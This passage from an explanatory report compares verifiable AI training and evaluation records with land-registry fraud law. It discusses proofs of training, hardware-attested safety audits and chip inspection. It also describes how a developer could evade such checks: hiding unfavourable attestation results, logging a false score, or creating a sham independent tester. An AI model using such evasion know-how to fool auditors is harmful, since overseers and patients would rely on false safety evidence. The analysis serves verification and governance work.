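| Akgül and colleagues | One LoRA step | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds |

These figures come from different hardware and settings, so they don't show which system is fastest. Xia and colleagues estimate that the proofs by Liao and colleagues take about a thousand times as long as the training steps themselves. Making the commitments took a further 156 to 554 seconds, and checking a proof took less than 4 seconds.

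Suppose the visit-note developer fine-tunes a 13-billion-parameter model for 2,000 steps, with one example per step. The training would take around eight minutes. At 249 seconds per step, the proofs would take almost six days, not counting the time for commitments. With 16 examples per step, they might take three months if the time grows in proportion. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that, for existing methods that prove the whole process, the work grows in proportion to the number of steps. The developer might accept the delay for a short, important fine-tuning run. These methods are far too slow for the initial training of a leading model, which has a vast number of steps and often hundreds of billions of parameters.

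The proof also covers a slightly different calculation from the one a chip normally performs. It works with whole numbers, so it needs a version of the training program that uses fixed-precision arithmetic instead of ordinary rounded arithmetic. The developer has to release the weights from that version, because the proof doesn't cover any other model. Akgül and colleagues report that the resulting models are 2% to 3% worse on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

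Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a different design could handle leading models. The developer would commit to its data, code and starting weights in advance, and to intermediate results during training. Independent devices would record the traffic between computers. An auditor would then challenge random parts of the training, and the developer would prove only those. They estimate that this would add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of training, and that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years. They list 13 open problems, and nobody has built the design yet. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

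### Proving a score instead of the training

The hospital may care more about how well the model performs than how the developer trained it. Liang and colleagues prove how the finished model performs without proving how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor picks the test texts, so the developer can't adapt the model to them. The developer then proves the model's loss on those texts. The proof takes an estimated 131 seconds or so for a 13-billion-parameter model and one text of 512 tokens, however long the training took. This estimate is the sum of separately measured parts of the calculation and excludes the one-off commitment to the weights.

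Proofs of a model's output have advanced faster than proofs of training. Xia and colleagues list a commercial system that handles 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. At that speed, the developer would need about 13 minutes to prove that the committed model had written 100 draft notes of 400 tokens each. The proof covers only the computer's calculations, so if doctors then judged whether each draft kept the necessary follow-up steps, the hospital would still have to trust their judgement.

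A verifier can accept a valid proof without trusting the developer, an auditor or a chip maker, but still relies on the mathematical assumptions behind the proof and on the people who turned the training program into equations. If those people left out a step, the proof could be valid for the wrong program.

### Attestation by hardware

An attestation is a signed statement by hardware that particular code ran on it. It usually comes from a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a chip that encrypts its memory and that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The process has three parts:

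1. Measurement: the chip hashes the software as it loads.
2. Signing: the chip signs that hash, along with hashes of any inputs and results, using a secret key that is not supposed to leave it.
3. Verification: the verifier checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the software's hash with that of a version it has inspected.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this to protect safety tests. The auditor loads encrypted test code and questions, and the developer loads encrypted weights. Neither side sees the other's secrets. The chip runs the test and signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, code and questions, and the statement goes into a tamper-evident log. A customer who later uses the model can get a signed statement that the answer came from the model that earned the logged score.

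For the visit-note model, this would stop the developer from testing one version and reporting another, editing the scoring program, or typing 96 instead of 91, all of which its own signature allows. The developer might still run the test five times and block four of the statements before they reached the log, because Schnabl and colleagues don't cover attacks that only stop messages from getting through. So the hospital would still want the developer to register its tests in advance.

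Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's cloud computers. It was slow and expensive because it used general-purpose processors. Running the model in the sealed environment cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same number of cores without it and 12 cents on an AI chip. It produced about 2 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the AI chip. Schnabl and colleagues expected that AI chips could reduce the extra cost to a factor of about five. The compressed model also scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full model, though other differences in the set-up explain part of the gap. A customer therefore has to check which version an attested score belongs to.

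Attestation can also support re-running. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that the built-in software of AI chips occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in their memory. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips. For each saved copy, the developer would have to produce a training transcript that leads to those weights, and the inspectors would re-run parts of the transcript to check it. The developer could no longer invent a training run, because the transcript would have to match records the chips made during training. Shavit acknowledges that many of the hundreds of thousands of AI chips already sold by 2023 lacked the security features this requires, and that adding them might be impossible.

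With attestation, the verifier has to trust that the chip's manufacturer designed it well and kept the signing keys safe. In the prototype, the manufacturer was Amazon, which also ran the computers. The verifier can ask for the same test on chips from several manufacturers, so that a false result would require all of the chips to fail. But this also makes a leak more likely, since any one broken chip could expose the weights and the test questions.

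The verifier also has to trust whoever has physical access to the machine. In 2025, researchers demonstrated physical attacks that could defeat protections in this kind of hardware. This matters especially when the developer is the suspect and keeps the chips in its own building. Scher and Thiergart had already warned that existing AI chips might not withstand attacks by a powerful state. The hospital faces weaker opponents. Moving the test to an independent data centre would also keep the developer away from the chips.

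### Unlawful data, poor tests and other models

Suppose 500 of the 50,000 patients in March's dataset had refused to let anyone use their records for training. The developer could still re-run every segment perfectly, prove every step and obtain a genuine signature from every chip, because these methods check what the computers did with the records, not how the developer obtained them. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes how a developer could answer an auditor's question about a private dataset and prove that it calculated the answer correctly. The developer could prove that all 50,000 records are marked as having consent, but the proof would be valid even if some marks were wrong, as with the licence labels discussed earlier.

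Tracing data to its source helps only if the source is reliable. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a trusted computer that can prove a report of rain came from a particular website, but not that it is raining. Similarly, the computer could prove that a patient record came from a hospital's database, but not that the doctor entered the right diagnosis.

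A verified score can also measure the wrong thing. If the visit-note test checks only whether each draft has a section on follow-up, a model could score 96 while recommending the wrong follow-up. Scher and Thiergart think that many important properties of AI systems may remain hard to verify even with secure hardware, because the science of evaluation is still young. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that inspectors might confirm that a model scored below a legal limit on a test of dangerous abilities, but someone would still need to show that a score below the limit meant the model was safe.

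A proof about one training run also doesn't rule out another. The developer could train the visit-note model exactly as it claims, prove every step, and train a second model on the same patients' records without logging it. A verifier could find the second model only with outside evidence, such as the accounting of chip-hours described earlier.

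## What happened when land registers accepted false documents?

Outside checks will miss some false entries in AI logs, and land registries have the same problem. For about four hundred years, strangers have relied on public land records when making very large purchases, and fraudsters have kept getting false documents into them. The damage a false document does depends on whether it enters a deeds register or a title register.

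### One sale under two kinds of register

Suppose Evans is selling a house to Ford. Evans bought it from Davis in 2010. Davis acquired it in 1985 by forging the signature of the owner, Clark, but neither Evans nor Ford knows this.

A deeds register is a public file of documents about land. Moss and Beck explain in *What is the issue with land registration?* (2022) that each deed is evidence that a transaction took place, but doesn't prove that the seller owned the land. Ford's lawyer therefore has to read the deeds from 2010, 1985 and earlier, and decide whether each seller had the right to sell. Ford can back out if the lawyer spots the forgery, but otherwise may pay for the house and get nothing, because Clark never sold it and Evans, who doesn't own it, can't transfer ownership.

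A title register is a public list of owners. In 1985 the registrar examined the transfer from Clark to Davis, saw nothing wrong and entered Davis as the owner. Clark could probably have had that entry cancelled while Davis still held the house. But Ford needs to look only at the current entry, which names Evans. Once the registrar enters Ford's name, Ford owns the house, and Clark may be able to claim only money. (Countries differ on exactly when Clark loses the house.)

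Moss and Beck compare a deeds register to arithmetic that shows only the working, so readers must find the answer themselves, and a title register to the answer alone.

A title register saves a lot of labour. If a house changes hands ten times and each buyer's lawyer reads every earlier deed, the lawyers read 45 deeds in total, whereas a registrar examines ten transfers. Some places with deeds registers reduce the work by limiting how far back a buyer can insist on looking, generally to 15 years in Hong Kong.

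However, one mistake by the registrar affects everyone who later relies on the register. Suppose each examination has a 60% chance of exposing a forged deed. Four lawyers examining it independently over the years would all miss the forgery about 3% of the time, while a single registrar would miss it 40% of the time. The real difference is probably smaller, because the lawyers would all examine the same forged page and the same things might fool them.

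### From Scottish deeds to Torrens titles

One early attempt at a national deeds register in Scotland began in 1599 and ended ten years later, very incomplete, according to National Records of Scotland's *Dates covered by the sasine register* ("sasine" is the Scottish term for taking possession of land). A lasting register followed in 1617. The Scottish Parliament created it because, according to the preamble to the *Registration Act 1617*, sellers were taking large sums for land while hiding rights they had already granted to someone else, which made the purchase worthless. Parliament called this the "vniust concealing of sum privat Right".

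Parliament was therefore trying to create a complete record of deals, since buyers had no way to find out about earlier ones. Registers of Scotland's *Our history* describes the result as the world's first national land register. Its first entry gave a tailor named Robert Pitcairn a right to an annual rent.

A later Act required the register's keepers to note each document in a minute book as it arrived. The keeper and the person who brought the document both signed the note, and anyone could inspect the book for free. The keeper then had to register the documents in the same order. This made it hard to insert a back-dated deed, much as a hash chain does. It did not make a forged deed valid, and buyers' lawyers still had to read the chain of documents.

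In the 1850s, buyers in South Australia faced the same slow and expensive work. Robert Torrens, a former customs official, thought land could change hands more like merchant ships. The seller of a British ship surrendered its certificate to the registrar, who issued a new one to the buyer. Torrens also drew on the land registers of Hamburg and other Hanseatic cities, which the German lawyer Ulrich Hübbe had studied. His Real Property Act came into effect in July 1858, despite strong opposition from lawyers. Many other countries later adopted the system.

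Moss and Beck describe three principles behind it:

| Principle | Rule | In the sale to Ford |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | The register reflects the legal facts about the land and establishes them as true | The entry is enough to show that Evans owns the house |
| Curtain | Nobody looks behind the entry at the earlier deeds | Ford's lawyer doesn't read the 1985 transfer |
| Insurance, or indemnity | People who lose through fraud or a registrar's error receive compensation | Clark can claim money for the lost house |

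If the registrar accepts a forged transfer, the law may treat the new entry as correct even though the deeds show that it is wrong. Lawyers call this a bijural inaccuracy, meaning that the outcome under registration law differs from the outcome under ordinary property law. The Dutch scholars Jaap Zevenbergen and Hendrik Ploeger, whom Moss and Beck quote, regard it as the reverse of what the mirror principle was meant to achieve.

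Title registers also omit some rights and restrictions that bind an owner, including many rules on building and pollution, which other government agencies manage.

France, South Africa and the Netherlands still use deeds registers. Scotland began replacing its deeds register with a title register in April 1981, but 33 years later adopted a hybrid of the two instead. The replacement was still under way in May 2026, according to Registers of Scotland's *General Register of Sasines*. Moss and Beck take this as evidence that a pure title register did not suit Scotland. They also argue that Torrens title registration was partly a solution to poor paper indexes, a problem that modern databases have removed.

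### How the false documents got in

The simplest fraud is to impersonate the owner. In most American states, an owner must sign a deed in front of a notary, but New America's *Can the Blockchain Reduce Property Fraud?* points out that a fraudster can pose as the owner before a notary who is either innocent or complicit. The real owner may not find out that anyone has recorded a deed.

Some impostors don't need a fake document. Consult Hyperion's *Is the blockchain smarter than an estate agent?* recounts a case in which someone changed their name to that of a house's owner, Penelope Hastings, obtained a passport and took it to the solicitors. If the solicitors had called the passport office, it would have correctly confirmed that the passport was valid, but it would not have told them that its holder had only just taken the name.

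Other fraudsters never meet anyone and instead forge a document, such as a transfer of the land, a mortgage on it, or a discharge, which removes a mortgage from the register. In a 1934 case in the High Court of Australia, a registrar had accepted a forged discharge shortly before registering a buyer as the new owner. The judges disagreed about whether the buyer took the land free of the mortgage. One of them, McTiernan, thought the buyer did not, because the discharge and the transfer had reached the registrar together, so the buyer had never dealt with an owner whose land was registered as free of the mortgage.

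A fraudster can also invent an owner. In *Gibbs v Messer*, an Australian appeal that the Privy Council decided in 1891, someone fraudulently transferred Messer's land into the name of "Hugh Cameron", who did not exist. The land was then mortgaged in that name to lenders acting in good faith, and the registrar entered the mortgage too. In a 1905 judgment (copy from the National Library of New Zealand), the Privy Council summarized these facts and treated the case as proof that a register may not be conclusive even for an honest party.

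Messer got her land back. The law journal note *Breskvar v. Wall* quotes Lord Watson's description of Cameron as "a fictitious and non-existing transferee", who could not prevent her return to the register. The lenders lost their mortgage even though they had read and believed the register, because Lord Watson held that the law protected only people who dealt with the actual registered owner. Alexi's *Can a forger who uses his name on a fraudulent deed obtain...* reproduces his statement that people who deal with a forger using the owner's name "do not transact on the faith of the register".

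Finally, a fraudster can misuse a document that the owner really signed. Breskvar v Wall, the subject of that journal note, began when a couple signed a transfer of their land as security for a loan and left the buyer's name blank. The lender filled in the name of his grandson, who became the registered owner. An examiner who compared the couple's signatures on the transfer with other signatures of theirs would have found that they matched.

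### Froom v Lafontaine: a genuine mortgage and a disputed authority

In 2023 the Court of Appeal for Ontario had to decide what to do with a mortgage whose signature nobody questioned. Pallett Valo's *Court Of Appeal Holds Mortgage Not Fraudulent Despite Misappropriated Corporate Authority* (2024) sets out the facts:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | A company, 1285310 Ontario Limited, buys a house in Toronto. Arthur Froom is its only registered director and officer and holds all its shares |
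| 2011 | Froom's former spouse, Sonia Lafontaine, arranges a notice in the government's company records that names her as the only director and officer. She also takes over the company's bank accounts |
| 2014 | Lafontaine borrows $100,000 for the company, later increased to $300,000, with the house as security |
| March 2019 | She stops making payments |
| 2021 | The lender asks a court to enforce the mortgage |

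Froom and Lafontaine disagreed about whether she had authority to take control. The company argued that she had none and that the mortgage was therefore a "fraudulent instrument", which is void under Ontario's Land Titles Act. Cook, in *Mortgage provided by corporate borrower with apparent authority is not a fraudulent instrument*, notes that people commonly use this rule against those who pose as a borrower without the true owner's knowledge.

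Under the Act, a mortgage is fraudulent if a "fraudulent person" grants it. That means someone who forges the document, someone who does not exist, or someone who knowingly pretends in the document to be the registered owner. The court found that neither Lafontaine nor the company fitted any of these descriptions:

- **Forgery.** The court agreed with an earlier decision that forgery is a matter of "authenticity, not truth". Lafontaine had signed the papers herself, and she had authority to act for the company even if she had gained control of it by fraud.
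- **A fictitious person.** Lafontaine and the company both existed.
- **Pretending to be the owner.** The company really was the registered owner, and Lafontaine claimed only to be acting for it.

The lender could therefore enforce the mortgage. The court did not want to make outsiders investigate a company's internal affairs when nothing looked irregular. The company can try to recover its loss from Lafontaine, but Pallett Valo doubts it would succeed.

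Ontario courts have since applied the same reasoning to a sale. Gardiner Roberts' *Transfer by corporate property owner not a fraudulent instrument* describes a buyer who bought land from a company in 2021 without notice of fraud. The trial judge held that the sale was valid even if a fraudulent document had been involved when the company acquired the land in 2016.

The court's distinction matches the one between authenticity and accuracy in a log. Froom's case also shows how a false statement in one record can affect another. The land register correctly named the company as the owner. If anything was false, it was the 2011 notice in the company records, which the lender relied on when it accepted Lafontaine's signature. Similarly, a manager who holds an AI developer's signing key could log an approval to release the visit-note model after the safety committee had refused it. A hospital that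 checked the signature would find it valid but learn nothing about the committee's decision.

### Would a blockchain have stopped these frauds?

*Blockchains, trust and land administration* (2017), by Griggs, Thomas and two colleagues, comes closest to testing whether a tamper-evident record can keep false entries out of a register. They examined four common land frauds and found that a blockchain register would have prevented two of them. They concluded that a blockchain may help where the process leading up to registration is unreliable, but that it cannot help check whether an entry is true once somebody has registered it.

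This was an exercise in legal reasoning, so the score of two out of four doesn't mean that a blockchain would stop half of all land fraud. The result depends heavily on which frauds one picks. Suppose a register accepts a transfer only if someone signs it with the owner's secret digital key. Applied to the frauds described above, the reasoning would run roughly as follows:

| Fraud | Could it succeed on the blockchain register? |
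|---|---|
| Forging a transfer, mortgage or discharge | Not without the key of the person whose right it affects |
| Impersonating the owner | Not without the owner's key, but the impostor could claim to have lost it and ask for a new one |
| Inventing an owner | Yes, if the fraudster can get the real owner's key and nobody checks who "Hugh Cameron" is |
| Misusing a genuine signature or authority | Yes, because the signature is valid |

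Impersonation is the hardest case to design for. If nobody can replace a lost key, an owner who loses the phone holding it could be unable to sell the house. If an official can replace it, the impostor with the Penelope Hastings passport can ask that official for a new key, and the official still has to decide who the owner is.

Most of the benefits in the table come from digital signatures, which an ordinary database can also require. In *Blockchain Land Transfers*, Ooi, Soh and Soh survey many possible designs and apply them to land transfers in England. They similarly conclude that the features needed to avoid a blockchain's main weaknesses also reduce its advantages over an ordinary electronic database.

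The four-fraud test found that a blockchain would make a difference in preventing fraud in half the cases, but *Fractionalised land interests* (Cantatore, Galloway and Parsons, 2020) summarises it as finding no conceivable difference. The paper is more accurate in repeating the other doubts of Griggs and colleagues, who thought that blockchains would struggle with mortgages, easements (such as a right to cross a neighbour's land) and joint ownership, all of which are routine in existing registers.

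### What became of the pilots

In May 2015, an announcement that Honduras would build a land registry on a blockchain prompted a lot of enthusiasm. About a year later, GIM International's *Blockchain for Land Administration* reported that the project had stalled. The people behind it had found that property rights are complicated and governments move slowly.

Georgia got much further. Its registry and the blockchain company Bitfury had anchored 1.5 million land titles by the time New America published *Evaluating the Hype* (2019). Anchoring means regularly writing hashes of the register's contents to a public blockchain. The registry still decides what goes into the register. Georgia was an easy case, because its register already covered nearly all the country's land and the World Bank ranked the country third in the world for ease of registering property. GIM International warned that in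 many other countries the main difficulties come earlier, in recording people's rights for the first time and settling boundaries.

Sweden's land registration authority tested a blockchain system for house sales with the company ChromaWay and several banks from 2016 to 2018, but did not put it into regular use. According to Thomson Reuters' *Blockchain solving real estate problems*, in a trial involving the United Nations Development Programme, the parties to a sale still had to take a paper deed to a government office before anything went onto the blockchain. A false deed that the office accepted would have gone onto the blockchain too. South Australia, where the Torrens system began, announced a trial in 2019 that would divide apartments into 20 tradeable shares and record the shares on a blockchain, while keeping the Torrens register.

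Outside reviewers were mostly unimpressed. Vos, Lemmen and Beentjes (2017), who worked at the Dutch land registry, thought the technology was not yet mature enough for land administration. Konashevych (2020) cited multiple failed pilots and argued that private blockchains, which only approved parties can run, are not a significant advance. Von Wangenheim found very few successful large-scale applications, but thought anchoring could reassure people who feared that officials would secretly alter a digital register, which is a real benefit in a country with corrupt officials.

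The pilots also raised the problem of correcting mistakes. *Prerequisites for Incorporating Blockchain into a Registry* (Pichel, 2017) observes that every existing register contains errors, and advises registries to clean up their records before moving them to a ledger that nobody can change. GIM International gives an example from June 2016, when a hack or a coding error on the Ethereum blockchain sent about $60 million in digital currency to the wrong recipient, and there was no registrar to reverse the transfer. Most of Ethereum's users later agreed to switch to a new version of the chain that returned the money, but a homeowner whose property had been mortgaged with forged documents could hardly organise a similar switch.

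### How far the comparison with AI records goes

Like a deeds register, an AI log keeps signed statements in order, and its operator can accept a statement without reading it. But the hospital treats the log like a title register when it finds the score of 96 and starts using the model without examining the evidence behind that entry. Unlike a buyer under Torrens's system, the hospital has no registrar who has checked the entry and no fund that will pay if it is wrong.

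AI logs do share several features with land registers. A false statement has to get past whoever controls entry only once, and later readers tend to accept it. Checking takes so much work that most readers won't repeat it. A land buyer would have to read decades of deeds, and a hospital would have to re-run an evaluation or part of a training run. Most readers also don't know the writer. A hospital that has never met the developer's staff can't judge their honesty any better than the lenders could judge "Hugh Cameron".

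A developer could copy Hugh Cameron's trick by setting up a testing company with an independent-sounding name and having it log the 96. Every signature would be valid, and the hospital would believe that an outsider had confirmed the score. To prevent this, somebody has to check who owns and runs the testing company. An outright forgery in another evaluator's name is easier to prevent, as long as that evaluator protects its key.

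The largest difference between a land register and an AI log is that a land registrar is a public official who can demand documents and refuse a transfer that looks wrong. Nobody has a general public duty to check that a score is right before it is logged. A neutral platform that runs the training itself, as in the AIBoMGen prototype, would come closer to the registrar's role, but it would attest only to the work it had run.

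Land registers also benefit from owners who complain. Messer wanted her land back and could point to the exact entry by which she had lost it. A few people are in a similar position with AI logs. A developer will object if an impostor logs a model in its name, and authors sued Anthropic over pirated copies of their books. But no particular person loses anything when a developer logs a false evaluation score. If the visit-note model really scored 91, the harm falls on patients who miss a follow-up months later, most of whom will never have heard of the score.

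## Should a false entry stand once others have relied on it?

In the "Hugh Cameron" case, Messer got her land back and the lenders lost their mortgage, although both were innocent. Judges must choose between innocent parties like these whenever a fraud is discovered after others have paid money because of a false entry, and they have not all chosen the same way.

Lawyers usually illustrate the problem with an example involving three people. A fraudster poses as A and transfers A's house to B, who pays the full price and becomes the registered owner. B later sells the house to C, who also pays and registers. By then the fraudster has vanished with B's money. B and C did nothing wrong, but only one person can have the house.

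| Rule | Who owns the house before B sells it? | Who owns it once C has registered? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that follows from a forgery is ever valid | A | A |
| Deferred indefeasibility | A | C |
| Immediate indefeasibility | B | C |

Indefeasibility is a registered owner's protection against most competing claims. B gets this protection on registration under the immediate rule, but only C gets it under the deferred rule. The outcomes therefore differ only while B still holds the house.

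### Immediate indefeasibility: Frazer and Breskvar

The leading case on the immediate rule, Frazer v Walker, came to the Privy Council from New Zealand. Mr and Mrs Frazer jointly owned a dairy farm. In 1961 Mrs Frazer borrowed £3,000 from a couple named Radomski, with the farm as security. She forged her husband's signature on the mortgage and persuaded a solicitors' clerk to witness it falsely. She repaid nothing, so the Radomskis sold the farm the next year to Mr Walker for £5,000. Neither they nor Walker knew about the forgery. Mr Frazer refused to accept the sale, and Walker sued for possession.

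Walker won in all three courts. In December 1966 (reported as 1967), the Privy Council held that registration had given the Radomskis a valid mortgage even though the document behind it was void. They could therefore sell the farm, and Walker could own it. Walker was in C's position and would probably have kept the farm under the deferred rule too. The case became a landmark for its ruling on the Radomskis, who were in B's position.

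Australia's High Court followed it in Breskvar v Wall (1971), the case of the blank transfer described earlier. The Breskvars had borrowed $1,200 from a man named Petrie. He had the land registered in the name of his grandson, Wall, and then sold it for $3,500 to a company called Alban, which knew nothing of the fraud. The Breskvars discovered the fraud and lodged a formal objection before the registrar had entered Alban's name, while Wall was still the registered owner.

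Under a Queensland statute, a transfer signed in blank was invalid, so the Breskvars argued that Wall had never owned the land and had nothing to sell. All seven judges ruled against them. Chief Justice Barwick described the Torrens system as "a system of title by registration", meaning that the registrar's entry creates the ownership, even if the document that led to it was defective. The Breskvars could have taken the land back from Wall, because he had gained it by fraud. But they had given Petrie the means to put Wall on the register, so their claim ranked behind Alban's even though it was older.

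### Deferred indefeasibility: Lawrence

Law Times' *Court looking for middle ground in Lawrence* recounts how, in November 2005, someone posing as Susan Lawrence agreed to sell her Toronto home for $318,000 to another impostor, who called himself Thomas Wright. "Wright" borrowed the money from a lender, Maple Trust, and the false transfer and the mortgage both went onto the register. A judge gave Lawrence her house back but left the mortgage on it, because the Ontario Court of Appeal had recently held that even a forged mortgage binds the owner once registered.

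In February 2007 five judges of the Court of Appeal unanimously removed the mortgage. Law Times' *Ruling returns title on home to fraud victim* describes the two theories they rejected. Lawrence's lawyer argued that every transaction resulting from a fraud is void, but under that rule anyone in Ontario might lose a house over a forgery several owners earlier. Maple Trust's lawyer argued that registration makes a title valid at once.

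The court chose the deferred rule, which lies between them. *Stanbarr Services Limited v. Metropolis Properties Inc* (Hourigan, 2018), a later judgment of the same court, quotes the reasoning that the person who deals with the fraudster "had an opportunity to avoid the fraud", while a later buyer has none. Nobody in the case was in C's position. Maple Trust lost because it had dealt with "Wright", which put it in B's position.

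Ontario's legislature had already acted after the earlier ruling. A fraudulent document registered there on or after 19 October 2006 has no effect, but an honest document registered after the fraudulent one can still be valid. Malaysia's land code also has the deferred rule.

### What each rule costs

Immediate indefeasibility saves work at every sale, because a buyer who reads the register does not also have to investigate whether the seller's signature is genuine. *The Duel between Immediate and Deferred Indefeasibility* (1999) compares how hard it would be for each side to prevent a fraud. At that time, a seller in the Australian state of Victoria had a paper certificate of title, and many forgers succeeded by getting hold of one. The article argues that the immediate rule is more efficient because an owner can lock up a certificate more easily than a buyer can investigate a stranger.

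This conclusion depends heavily on the certificate. Some Australian states did not issue certificates to owners, so those owners had none to protect. Locking one up would not have helped Mr Frazer much either, since the forger was his wife and co-owner. The article also reports an argument that identity checks are cheap, because Australian law already required banks to check new customers' documents under a points system.

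Under the immediate rule, an owner can lose a home without making any mistake. In a 1998 case, one Victorian judge expressed some sympathy for the old deferred rule, because "the ways of the fraudster are infinite and varied" and an owner has few means of defence. The immediate rule also does little to encourage care. In another Victorian case, a man had apparently forged his parents-in-law's signatures on a mortgage of their company's land. The bank's solicitors had company searches that showed the true position but overlooked it. The bank kept its mortgage, because only dishonesty or something close to it would have defeated its claim.

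Under deferred indefeasibility, the person who meets the fraudster has to do the checking, and A has some time to discover the fraud. It also makes every purchase riskier, since any seller might be an impostor. Whether A keeps the house depends partly on luck, because A loses it if C registers on Tuesday and A discovers the forgery on Wednesday.

It can also be hard to tell who is B and who is C. In 2009 a couple in Brampton, Ontario, registered a false discharge of their $280,801 mortgage from the lender Computershare. They kept making payments to avoid notice. In 2011 the bank CIBC lent them $252,800, believing the first mortgage had been discharged. The house sold for $297,754, too little to repay both lenders. practicePRO's *You can rely on the register except when you can't* explains that the first judge put Computershare ahead. He thought CIBC had dealt with fraudsters and might have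 asked how a couple in their financial position had paid off a mortgage. Gowling WLG's *Ontario court revisits priorities among multiple victims of mortgage fraud* (2017) reports that an appeal court reversed this because the couple had owned the house throughout, so CIBC was not dealing with an impostor and could rely on the register.

The Scottish property lawyer Kenneth Reid has pointed out that making land easier to buy makes it less secure to own. The immediate rule protects every buyer from earlier forgeries when she buys, but afterwards exposes her to new ones.

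### Correcting the register in England and Scotland

England and Wales have a more flexible rule. Under the Land Registration Act 2002, registration makes B the owner even if somebody forged the transfer, but A can ask the registrar or a court to correct the mistake. Lawyers call the correction rectification if it harms somebody's registered title. The outcome depends mainly on who is using the land:

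- **B is in possession.** B keeps the house unless B agrees to give it up, B's own fraud or carelessness contributed to the mistake, or leaving the register alone would be unjust.
- **B is not in possession.** A gets the house back unless there are exceptional circumstances.

Whichever of them loses the house can usually claim compensation. The Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, defends the emphasis on possession in *Updating the Land Registration Act 2002* (2018). It argues that money is less likely to make up for the loss if someone lives on the land or works it. For the same reason, it recommends stronger protection for A if A has never left.

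The Act does not clearly cover C. An entry is a mistake if the registrar would not have made it had they known the true facts at the time. But the registrar would have been right to register C, who bought from B, the registered owner. The Law Commission recommended treating C's entry as a mistake because it derives from B's, and treating the entries of D, E and everyone after them the same way. If a court looked at the chain and decided to leave one mistaken entry in place, later entries that depended on it would no longer count as mistakes.

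This would make it clearer that A's heirs could undo a chain of sales decades later, so the Law Commission also proposed a time limit. Ten years after the original mistake, the register would stay as it was, with exceptions if:

- the current owner agreed to the correction;
- the current owner's fraud or carelessness had contributed to the mistake;
- A was still in possession.

A could still claim compensation after ten years. The Law Commission argued that no owner is ever fully secure without a time limit, and that by then the public interest in a final register should outweigh A's interest in getting the land back. It chose ten years to match the period after which a squatter can apply for registered land.

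The people and organisations the Law Commission consulted were divided. A limit was supported by 20 of the 30 who answered on cases where B was in possession, but by only 14 of the 28 who answered on cases where B was not. Martin Wood, who opposed the limit, imagined a judge announcing that justice plainly required a correction but that the time limit prevented it. HM Land Registry, which keeps the register, called the limit "a solution without a problem". The National Trust wanted an exception for land that it conserves for the public, but the Law Commission replied that losing a home is just as hard on B whoever owned it before.

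The government responded in March 2021, and lawyers disagree about whether it rejected the ten-year limit. Field Court Chambers' *The Law Commission’s recommendations for updating the Land Registration Act 2002* (2021) reports that it did, and agrees with that decision because some mistakes stay hidden until the land next changes hands. Falcon Chambers' *Government’s response to the Law Commission’s review of the Land Registration Act* (2021) reports only that the government was "yet to be convinced" by the eight recommendations on correcting mistakes. The second account seems more likely to be right, because it names other proposals as the rejected ones, and the project page for the Law Commission's *Updating the Land Registration Act 2002* lists 40 of the 53 recommendations as accepted and ten as still under consideration. Griffin (2021), in *Updating the Land Registration Act 2002*, omits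 the limit from his summary of the accepted reforms, and found no date for putting even those into effect.

Scotland's hybrid register, which replaced its first title system in December 2014, gives A more protection. Registering a void deed no longer makes B the owner, so A keeps the house and can have the register corrected. C can become the owner by buying in good faith from a registered B, but only if B, or B followed by C, has possessed the land openly for at least a year. The year gives A a chance to notice that somebody else is living there.

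### A false score instead of a false transfer

Suppose the visit-note model scored 91 in May but the developer logged 96. A software company reads the entry, builds the model into a note-drafting service and sells the service to the hospital. Neither the company nor the hospital knows the score is false. The developer is the source of the falsehood, the software company is in B's position and the hospital is in C's.

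No court has applied the land rules to such a log, but they could work roughly as follows:

| Question | Immediate rule | Deferred rule |
|---|---|---|
| Can the software company be at fault for trusting the 96? | No | Yes, because it dealt with the developer and could have repeated the test |
| Can the hospital be at fault for trusting it? | No | No |
| How many notes in 100 does the model handle correctly? | 91 | 91 |

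The comparison with land fails in the last row. Ownership is a legal status, so a legislature can decide that a registrar's entry creates it, but a model's error rate does not depend on the law. If the hospital drafts 10,000 notes a month, it expects 400 with a missing follow-up step and gets about 900, whichever rule applies. The law could protect only the hospital's legal position, for instance by treating its decision to buy the service as reasonable.

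Even land law can uphold a right gained through a forged document without treating the forgery as genuine. *The Duel between Immediate and Deferred Indefeasibility* describes an Australian case in which an impostor posing as a Mr Grgic mortgaged the real Mr Grgic's land to a bank. The bank's registered mortgage stood, so the bank could recover its money from the land. But the court declared that Grgic, whose signature had been forged, was not personally liable for the promises in the mortgage.

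A false entry in a title register sometimes has to stand because two people also want the same house, and only one can have it. Nobody needs the score of 96 to stand, because correcting it takes no property from the hospital, which would want to know the true score as soon as possible. The argument for a ten-year limit fails here too, because nobody has built a life on the false score as B might have in A's house. A correction would still be welcome after 20 years. A time limit might be reasonable for lawsuits about the score, but not for correcting the record.

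Any protection for the hospital should also end when it learns the truth, whereas C can keep the house even after hearing about the forgery. If the hospital kept using the model for another year after learning that the true score was 91, it could hardly defend that decision by citing the old entry.

The deferred rule assumes that C has no way to detect the fraud, which is only partly true of the hospital. When it bought the service, the log may have been its only evidence. Once it uses the service, it sees drafts about its own patients, which the developer may never see. If its doctors carefully checked 200 drafts, they would find about 18 with a missing step, rather than the 8 or so they expected. The case for excusing the hospital therefore gets weaker the longer it uses the model without checking. A party's place in the chain may matter less than which checks it could reasonably have made.

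Licences for training data are closer to land, because there is an original owner who can lose a right. Suppose a website wrongly marks an author's dataset as free for commercial use, and a developer trains on it and logs the false licence. The log entry does not make the use lawful. A legislature could protect later users of the model and leave the author with a claim for money, but this would take a right from the author, just as Mr Frazer lost his farm under the immediate rule. The developer's having logged the mistake would not be enough to justify that.

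A few log entries create the fact they record. A company might rule that a model is approved for release once the head of safety signs an approval entry. The entry is then the approval itself, like an entry in a title register, and staff who release the model relying on it have a good argument that they had permission. The entry still does not show that the approval was wise or that the model is safe.

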